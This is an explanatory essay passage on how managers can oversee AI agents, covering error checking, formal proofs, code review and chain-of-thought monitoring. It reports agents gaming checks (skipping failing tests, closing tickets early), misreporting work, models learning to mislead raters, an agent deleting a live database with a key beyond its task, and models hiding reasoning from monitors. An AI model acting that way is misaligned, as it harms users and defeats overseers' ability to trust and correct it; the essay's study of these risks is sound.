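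Buying a second model from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 open-weight models and used their internal activity to infer whether each accepted true and false claims. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly under another method of inference. That share also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a firm may gain more from choosing a more accurate second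 model than from switching companies.

### What a firm can do with an agent but not with an employee

So far the comparison favours people, but employers can examine an agent more thoroughly than they have ever been able to examine a person. Kelly and colleagues, for example, collected 58,752 answers from their 18 models. A firm that tries an agent on 3,000 typical cases and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on such cases is below 0.1 percent. No job candidate would agree to such a long test, and fatigue would affect the results if one did. The firm can also keep a full log of the agent's actions and rewrite its instructions overnight, without having to retrain or risk offending an employee.

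Most usefully, a manager can run a copy of an AI agent again on the same case. If the head of billing suspects that her agent treats customers with foreign names more harshly, she can rerun a case with only the name changed and compare the results. The same test would be less reliable with an employee, who would remember the first file.

Rerunning a case also shows her whether an error is random or consistent. If an agent gets the case wrong in 3 runs out of 30, the error is mostly random, and she can have three copies do the work and take the majority answer. At a 10 percent error rate, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If the agent gets the case wrong in all 30 runs, voting will not help, and she needs a different instruction or a different checker. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend asking a model the same question in slightly different ways, and observe that people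 would not tolerate such repeated questioning.

These advantages make up for much of what the manager loses, as long as somebody knows the right answers to the test cases and the cases resemble the work.

### Which management methods carry over

In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders are more optimistic about the comparison than in their article on mistakes. They studied Anthropic's account of how it built a research tool in which a lead agent hands out work to others, and found that much of it read like a management textbook. The agents did better with a clear objective, a description of the expected output, guidance on tools, and boundaries. They also did better when they could try again and share their results directly. Schneier and Sanders advise managers to delegate, iterate, share information and measure. They also note that, unlike human staff, agents can be taken on in whatever numbers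 a firm needs at once, and that their abilities change much faster than people's.

The two articles are compatible because they concern different parts of a manager's job. Clear instructions help any subordinate that can follow them. Catching errors depends on how the subordinate fails, and AI agents resemble people less in that respect. BCG's report similarly says that agents need both the methods firms use for people and those they use for equipment.

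Some experts think the difference between AI agents and human subordinates is overstated. *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG asked a panel whether agents need new management methods, and about a quarter of its members called the idea AI exceptionalism. They have a point about setting aims, limiting access and auditing results, which firms have done for centuries. But firms' usual spot checks, promotions and second opinions depend on independent errors and human motives, which agents may not have.

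### What would show that the comparison holds

The most direct test would give experienced managers the same amount of information about an employee's past work and an AI agent's, then ask them to predict which of the next hundred tasks each will get right. If the managers predict the agent as accurately as the employee, their ordinary behavioural understanding also applies to agents. Vafa and colleagues ran the AI half of this experiment, without human workers for comparison.

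People could also take all four versions of each question in *Humanity's First Exam*, with several weeks between versions so that they forget their earlier answers. If they get just one version of a question wrong as often as the models do, human skill is less consistent than managers believe, and the objection to agents is much weaker.

The evidence on copies would have to come from firms. A company that uses both staff and agents for the same work could count each group's daily errors and compare how widely the totals vary. It would need to keep counting through at least one change of model to find out whether the old model's record predicts the new one's mistakes.

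## Whether results can be judged by someone who could not have produced them

Counting an agent's errors only works if somebody can recognise them. The head of billing could not have written her program, so she can judge its results only if judging work takes less skill than doing it. Defenders of outcome control usually assume that it does. They are right about some kinds of work, and mathematicians can explain exactly why.

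### Why checking can be easier than producing

A child can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, even if she could never have solved the puzzle. Similarly, few people could say which two numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 does.

In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP also has a quick method for finding a solution. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

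The easy check also works in only one direction. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a similarly short way to prove, for such problems in general, that no solution exists. Software faults are similar. If one customer returned his goods and still gets a reminder, the head of billing can confirm from her ledger that the billing program is faulty, but no check that short would prove that this will never happen.

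In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalized the popular belief that discovering facts about a program is harder than checking facts somebody else proposes. They also proved a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks. Rice's theorem implies, roughly, that if a question about what programs do is interesting, no mechanical method can answer it correctly for every program. So even if checking is easier than discovery, no method of checking always works.

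Two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, have argued about how much of this applies outside mathematics. Wentworth thinks people generalise too freely from NP, whose problems have easily checked solutions by definition. He gives an example where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

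Christiano, who helped to propose debate between AI models, replies that this shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it a foot tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but a buyer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Buyers can likewise ask for a plainer program if they get one they can't understand.

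That is good advice for a manager, who can reject work she cannot judge. If an agent ranks suppliers by a formula she cannot follow, she can ask for a ranking based on price, delivery time and returns instead. The simpler ranking may be slightly worse, but she will be able to tell if it is wrong.

Wentworth replies that people cannot easily check all the properties they care about. A buyer can see an office chair's colour in the shop, but she may need months to discover how the chair affects her back. Asking for another chair does not help if she cannot tell which is better. Christiano accepts that some properties are hard to check, but he thinks the easy ones still make a large difference to what people can safely delegate.

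How far a manager can rely on checking depends on how much of what she wants is easy to check. In strategy, very little is. A firm that follows an agent's advice to enter a new market will learn in five years how that went, but never how the alternative would have gone. In research, a specialist can often check an answer but will find it much harder to judge whether the question was worth asking. In a large codebase, a change may do exactly what the manager requested and still break something in a file that neither she nor the agent looked at.

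### A proof that people could trust before they understood it

The best example of easy checking dates from October 2026, and it happens to concern the difficulty of finding solutions.

A shift rota might depend on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether Ana works on Monday, and on rules that each require at least one of three things to be true. One rule might be that Ana works on Monday, or Ben does, or Carla does not. A manager can check a finished rota by reading down the list of rules. Finding one by trying every combination can take far longer, because thirty decisions allow about a billion rotas and each further decision doubles the number. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

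In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method can escape this kind of growth. For *n* decisions, every method needs a time of at least about 2^(*cn*), where *c* is some fixed number above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the hypothesis false. The model's algorithm takes a time of roughly

*2^(n · log log n / √log n)*

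leaving out constants and smaller factors. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is.

Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself but that the hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI had published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Anthropic had released its own proof, and two researchers had already posted simpler ones. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to study the proof with Ryan Williams. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

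A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of the prover's reputation or how clear the proof is.

However, the kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its writer intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Suppose somebody carelessly defined "rota" to include only rotas with no decisions in them. Lean would then accept a proof that a computer can fill in every rota instantly. The theorem would be true under that definition but useless for rotas that do involve decisions.

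Somebody who knows both the field and Lean's language must therefore read the statement. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, within a day of the announcement. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. He also worked out, though the paper does not mention it, that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm will never produce a real rota faster. A manager who had asked for a faster scheduling method would have received a correct theorem that she could not use.

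Reading statements is still far less work than reading proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

How far a Lean check can be trusted also depends on whether someone might be trying to cheat. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for both. One command lists the axioms a proof relies on, which exposes any step the prover left unproved. In the strictest procedure, the user writes the statement herself, and a tool called comparator checks in isolation whether the submitted proof proves that statement.

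Even this procedure had a flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a kernel fault, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separate checker lacked that fault but had another, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Such a proof would have to be a deliberate trick, though, and several separate proofs, some by people, have now refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

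A firm could use the same method on its own software. An agent might prove that the billing program sends a reminder to every customer whose payments total less than their invoices, and to nobody else. The proof would be valid even if the program failed to account for credit notes, because the statement it proved doesn't mention them. For ordinary software, writing a complete statement of what the program should do can take as much work as writing the program.

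### When the result was not the whole aim

A result can also be correct without giving people the understanding they wanted from it. In 1985 Fortnow, then a new graduate student, spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

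Many mathematicians fear that AI will put their whole field in that position. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists argue that AI companies now produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

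Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says the meaning of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad. He works for one of the companies in question, but simpler proofs appeared quickly in October, which gives his prediction some support.

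The medallists' complaint also applies to offices. Counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure insight as long as solving them required it. Similarly, a firm may commission a yearly report on its competitors partly so that the employee who writes it gets to know them. If an agent writes the report, every sentence may be correct, but nobody at the firm will know its competitors, and a manager who judges only the report won't notice.

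### Work that passes the test but not the inspection

Most delegated work has nothing like Lean to check it. Software has tests, which run a program on chosen cases and compare its answers with the correct ones. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR measured how often code that passes such tests would be accepted into a project.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and it grades an AI model's solutions by running tests. METR asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions as they would any contribution, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code. To find out how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of those, so METR divided each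 model's approval rate by 68 percent. A model with 34 percent of its solutions approved would score 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not solve the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise code after a review, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. But the comparison favors tests in one respect, because people had written these tests for known problems. The head of billing has 61 tests that the agent wrote for its own work. Like the automatic grader, she can see that the tests passed but not what a maintainer would see.

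Bad code, like the bad chair, causes trouble later. She might reasonably say she does not care about elegant code, but she will care when the firm changes its payment terms and the next agent, or an expensive contractor, has to make sense of the program.

### Training on approval

A subordinate can learn which errors a weak judge misses, and this may be a worse problem than the missed errors themselves. Many AI models are trained partly to produce the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If the raters cannot always tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, training rewards both.

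Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to win human approval, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but these were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try.

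Those models were small and are now old, but the problem has persisted. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company later attributed the flattery partly to training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Developers can avoid gullible raters by rewarding results that a computer checks, but an agent can then exploit flaws in the check. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to make a set of failing tests pass. The agent marked the tests so that the computer would skip them. Another user judged an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' support requests, and it began to close requests before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

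### Finished in a way nobody wanted

Those two stories come from a collection of 163,487 posts about AI agents, which Mittal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gathered from eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect or want, and left out tasks that were too hard for the agent. Software trained to recognise such cases found 6,623 of them in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 kinds.

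| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Passed a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% |

None of these figures is a failure rate, because people post about what they notice and what annoys them, and nobody knows how many tasks went well. In one typical case, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had left one unchanged. A manager who looked only at the finished product might not have found out for months.

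The researchers also showed short descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five kinds. The users thought the most serious kinds were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who had not. Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, a failure that is visible in its replies. Only one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. Such leaks may be rare, or they may have happened to some of the other 13 without their knowing.

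These are opinions from small groups about what people notice, not a test of it. When Mittal and colleagues first asked the 73 users to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. The failures they recalled most often were not the ones that most people later recognised from the descriptions. This suggests that a manager's memory of how her agent usually goes wrong is a poor substitute for the written log she is supposed to keep.

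### Why measuring one thing starves another

The economists Holmström and Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why a good measure of only part of a job can be worse than no measure. Their argument is about pay and makes few assumptions.

A worker divides his effort between a task that his employer can measure, such as speed, and one she cannot, such as care. He does not mind working a certain amount, say 40 hours a week, or how he divides those hours. Both tasks are essential, so speed without care is worthless. Suppose the value of a week's work is the hours he spends on speed multiplied by the hours he spends on care.

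On a fixed wage, he has no reason to refuse when she asks him to divide his time equally, and the week is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If she offers a bonus for speed, every hour he moves from care to speed earns him money without adding to his hours, so he moves them all and the week is worth 40 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus might persuade him to work 50 hours, but 50 × 0 is still 0, so under these assumptions she does best to offer no bonus.

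Real jobs are less extreme, because careless work is usually worth something and most people have some pride. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores. These teachers may neglect their pupils' curiosity and clear expression, which the tests do not measure.

The argument applies more naturally to training, where rewards shape what a model tends to do, than to a manager setting an agent a target. AI agents do not want bonuses, so it does not apply directly there. Training that rewards a model for passing tests does not similarly encourage it to keep its code readable. A manager can make this worse by asking an agent to "make all the tests pass" instead of stating the purpose, such as "make sure only people who owe us money get reminders."

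Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A firm could do this with agents by having one write the program and another, which is not rewarded for finishing quickly, look for customers the program treats wrongly.

### How many successes rule out a disaster

Suppose that the manager can recognise every failure, and that her agent has never had one. As with the record of 200 correct programs, that does not prove that the failure rate is zero, and a short calculation gives the limit for a record of any length. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is

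*(1 − p)^n*

The largest failure rate reasonably consistent with her record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A clean record therefore gives her useful evidence about ordinary mistakes but almost none about disasters. To rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, she needs about 30,000 successes. At one run every working day, that would take 120 years. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the record no longer applies, so she would have to complete about 240 runs each working day to finish in time.

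A judge who misses errors needs even more runs. If the head of billing notices only 40 percent of failures, a failure rate of *p* looks to her like 0.4*p*, so the limit rises from 3/*n* to 7.5/*n*, and she needs 75,000 runs that look successful.

The firm could speed this up by running the agent on 30,000 simulated cases, but somebody or something has to judge each result. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The simulation also has to include whatever would trigger the disaster.

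Accepting the risk may be sensible if the damage is small. But if a failure would cost $5 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one means an expected loss of $500 per run. The risk also adds up across firms. If a thousand firms each run such an agent ten times a day, they will have one such failure a day on average.

### Nine seconds

PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, had a disaster on April 24, 2026. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes it, based on the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane.

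Crane had given a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out, along with explicit safety rules. When its login details did not work, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The key gave full access to the company's storage, including permission to delete. The volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, and the storage provider did not ask for confirmation. The agent deleted the live database and its backup.

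Car rental firms lost their reservations and new customer sign-ups. Thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane was at his computer when it happened. He is an experienced developer with all the domain understanding that the head of billing lacks, and he could see at once that the result was terrible. But the deletion did its harm immediately, so in the formula for the value of a check, the chance that he would correct the error in time was zero.

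Any safeguard had to be in place before the agent started. Crane or his storage provider could have used a key that did not allow deletion, kept the backup somewhere else, or required a second person to confirm. Crane puts much of the blame on the tools. He has an interest in doing so, but he is right that their designers expected human users, who rarely delete a company's data in nine seconds.

### How far outcome control can reach

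Ouchi sorted work by how well an organisation can measure its results and how well it understands the steps that produce them. For a manager who could not have done the work herself, it also matters how much of the requirement her check covers and whether she gets the result in time to act on it.

| Kind of work | What she can check | How far outcome control reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, matching two sets of accounts | The whole requirement, by a mechanical test | All the way, if the requirement is right |
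| Online adverts, sorting customer emails | Results over many runs, with time to correct them | Most of the way, except for rare failures |
| Software, data analysis, long reports | What the work visibly does | Partway; someone who could do the work should inspect samples |
| Business strategy, choosing research topics | Very little for years | Hardly at all, unless small trials are possible |
| Deleting data, paying strangers, sharing secrets | The harm, after it has happened | Not at all; the firm has to set limits beforehand |

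A firm can sometimes move a task up the table. Sending reminders belongs in the bottom row if they go out immediately, but in the second row if they are held overnight. Someone has to recognize which row a task is in, though, and that takes some knowledge of the work. Crane knew the work well, yet he believed he had delegated a routine job on a copy of his system. A manager who does not know what a storage key can do would be even less likely to see that the job belonged in the bottom row.

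## Whether an agent's own account of its reasoning gives the manager understanding

A manager who cannot check an agent's result can still ask how the agent reached it. If the head of billing asks her agent why it tested for duplicate payments but not for credit notes, it will give her a fluent answer within seconds. People who think oversight requires understanding a subordinate's reasoning would want her to have that answer, as long as it is true.

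### What an agent writes about its work

An agent's model writes all its text the same way, one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece based on everything that comes before it. The text differs in when the model writes it and why.

The agent writes a plan before it acts. The plan stays in the text the agent works from, so it influences the later steps, but the agent can still depart from it.

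An AI agent writes a chain of thought as it works. Developers improve this writing by giving the agent's model many problems and reinforcing whatever led to right answers. This makes the text useful to the model, but not necessarily an accurate record of its reasoning. Each word also results from an enormous number of calculations inside the model, most of which the text does not show.

An agent writes its summaries and explanations after it has done the work. When the head of billing asks her question, the model writes its answer largely from the transcript of the afternoon's work, much as a colleague who had read the file might. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and can change from one run to the next.

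Managers often see only a summary of the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but never the original, and that Anthropic's most capable models showed no reasoning by default. The Stack reported that up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks.

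Li, Ma and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that summarising can also remove hesitation and make reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the billing agent wrote "not sure whether returns matter here, moving on", a summary might leave out the one remark that would have helped its manager.

### True accounts and useful ones

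An agent's account of its reasoning is faithful if it matches what caused the action, and monitorable if it is good enough to reveal a problem to whoever is reading it. Li and colleagues measure monitorability by whether a given monitor, human or AI, detects the problem more accurately than a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before.

An agent's account of its reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose an agent cannot get a test to pass and writes, "This test is out of date, so I will skip it." The test is up to date, and the agent skips it because its training rewarded runs without failures. The stated reason is false, but a manager who reads it still learns that the agent is about to skip a test.

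An agent's account can also be true without the manager understanding it. "Keep only records where doc_type is 2" may accurately describe how the billing program loses its credit notes. A programmer who knew the firm's database would see the problem, but the head of billing would miss it, so whether the account is monitorable depends on who reads it.

Even a capable reader who has the correct answer can miss a fault in a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges some code, a model's reasoning about its security, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked them to rate the analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model, the judges matched the human rating 42 percent of the time, while always choosing the most common rating would have matched it 53 percent of the time. In one case, all three judges accepted an explanation in which hidden characters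 caused a program to overrun its memory. Human reviewers rejected it because the commands involved cannot behave that way.

Li and colleagues also found a monitor that could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so this result is no evidence that the reasoning text helped. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that in other settings, reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

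METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* offers one explanation for why an unfaithful chain of thought can still be informative, comparing it to a scratchpad. When a person multiplies two long numbers on paper, her working shows roughly what she is doing, even though she isn't trying to describe her thinking, because she can't do the multiplication without it. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a model's need for the scratchpad doesn't guarantee that the text will be informative. The paper separates which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. An agent might need notes to compare forty suppliers but write nothing about favouring the one its manager seemed to like.

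### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for that kind of omission by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in an average of 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models are now old. They could also answer the test questions without writing out any reasoning, and the scratchpad argument gives the least reason to expect a useful record for questions of that kind.

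A hint can expose a justification that the model made up for an answer it had already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. First, the model may need to write something to reach its answer, even though the words don't reflect the calculation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer gets worse as it should. Second, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see, in which case a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning should make the model do worse.

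Davies and Bearman found that by October 2026 no leading developer had published results for a full set of such tests. Anthropic's published audits still showed some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models.

The head of billing can run a rough version of the hint test herself. She might ask an agent ten times to choose between three payment services, and ten more times after adding that her director likes the second one. Suppose the agent picks the second service twice without the remark and nine times with it. If the agent cites only fees and customer support in all nine explanations, she knows that most of them leave out the real reason for the choice.

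### What models now do without writing it down

The scratchpad argument is weaker for a model that can do more reasoning without writing it down. In December 2026 AISI published evidence that models are gaining this ability. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier could do this for problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

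*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and reached a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

AISI also found that recent models can control the content of their visible reasoning better than earlier models could. When researchers told them to leave something out, they succeeded more often, though they struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI was still describing models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring.

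These tests measure what models can do when instructed. AISI gave no figures for how often models hide reasoning in ordinary use, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. A manager therefore has no particular reason to think that her agent is concealing anything, but she has less reason than a year ago to assume that its written reasoning will include everything that mattered.

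In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's researchers found that models reason better without writing when their pretraining has gone better. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the researchers measured its success by how well the model predicts. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved its ability to reason without writing. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, could increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

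If they are right, developers cannot fix the problem just by avoiding some mistake, because models improve in large part through better pretraining. Developers may be able to slow the trend, though. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to keep their reasoning informative worked in several settings, including on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Nobody yet knows how well the gains last through further training. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had called monitoring models' reasoning a "fragile opportunity".

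Forty minutes of mathematics is still much less than an afternoon of programming, so an agent on a long job has to write a good deal down. But the decisions a manager would most like to know about can be very small. A person can decide in two seconds that credit notes don't matter, and an agent could easily do the same without writing it down.

### People give false reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left, but no one gave position as a reason. Nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position had affected their choice.

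In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when the researchers asked for a detergent. Across eight word pairs, the memorised words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

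Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that the shoppers in the stockings study probably looked at the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one if it seemed no worse. On that account, the shoppers were right to deny that position affected their choice, which depended on the order in which they saw the pairs.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this difficulty in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, because they knew that the reasons people gave were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. Three times out of 15, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in about 13 percent of these trials, or 26 percent at most if those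 who later said they had suspected something are included. In the rest, people missed the switch, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and defended a choice they had never made with as much confidence and detail as they gave for their real choices. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

People may know more about why they refused a loan or fired a supplier than about why they chose one stranger's face over another, a choice that matters little. Still, these experiments make it harder to argue that a manager must know the real cause of each decision. A director who asks his head of billing why she phoned one customer and wrote to another may get an explanation she made up on the spot, in good faith, and firms have long operated with such explanations.

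Employees' explanations have mostly given managers claims they could check. If the head of billing says she phoned a customer because he is an old client who takes offence at letters, the director can check the file to see whether that is true. If it is, phoning was sensible, even if she had another motive. Her stated reason also helps the director predict how she will treat the next old client, and he can hold her to it.

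An agent's reasons can serve the same purposes. If an agent says, "I counted a customer as late 30 days after the invoice date," the head of billing can compare that claim with her payment terms, whether or not the sentence played any part in the model's calculations. Explanations can also improve predictions of a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that one AI model could predict another's answers more accurately after reading its explanation of a related answer. Accuracy rose for every model tested, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so a predictor that was right 70 percent of the time without an explanation would be right about 80 percent of the time with a good one. The predictors were AI models, and a busy manager might gain less.

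An agent's false reasons come from a different source than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched the guesses of outsiders, and concluded that both groups draw on the same common theories about why people do things. These theories are often right about people, so a director who believes a made-up reason is usually not far wrong.

A language model has learned the same theories of reasoning from human writing, but they describe how people reason. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.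 This explanation was false, but it would reassure a human reader because it describes the method children learn in school.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

An imperfect explanation is still worth having if it helps a manager spot wrong answers, but experiments suggest that explanations often make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from an AI model. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when they came with an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources.

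Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence.

An explanation that makes people accept more of everything can improve the average result when the AI is nearly always right, but it makes the overseer's check less valuable. The head of billing's check was worth about $270 per program when she noticed 40 percent of serious errors and sent back 5 percent of sound programs. Suppose a reassuring explanation lowers those figures to 30 and 3 percent, though she probably feels better informed. She now averts $240 of harm per program instead of $320, and false alarms cost $28.50 instead of $47.50,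 so her check is worth about $210 per program, $60 less than before.

Explanations can help when they make an answer quicker to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's advice. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI also marked its route, since following a line is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, which people could check without help, the marked route made little difference.

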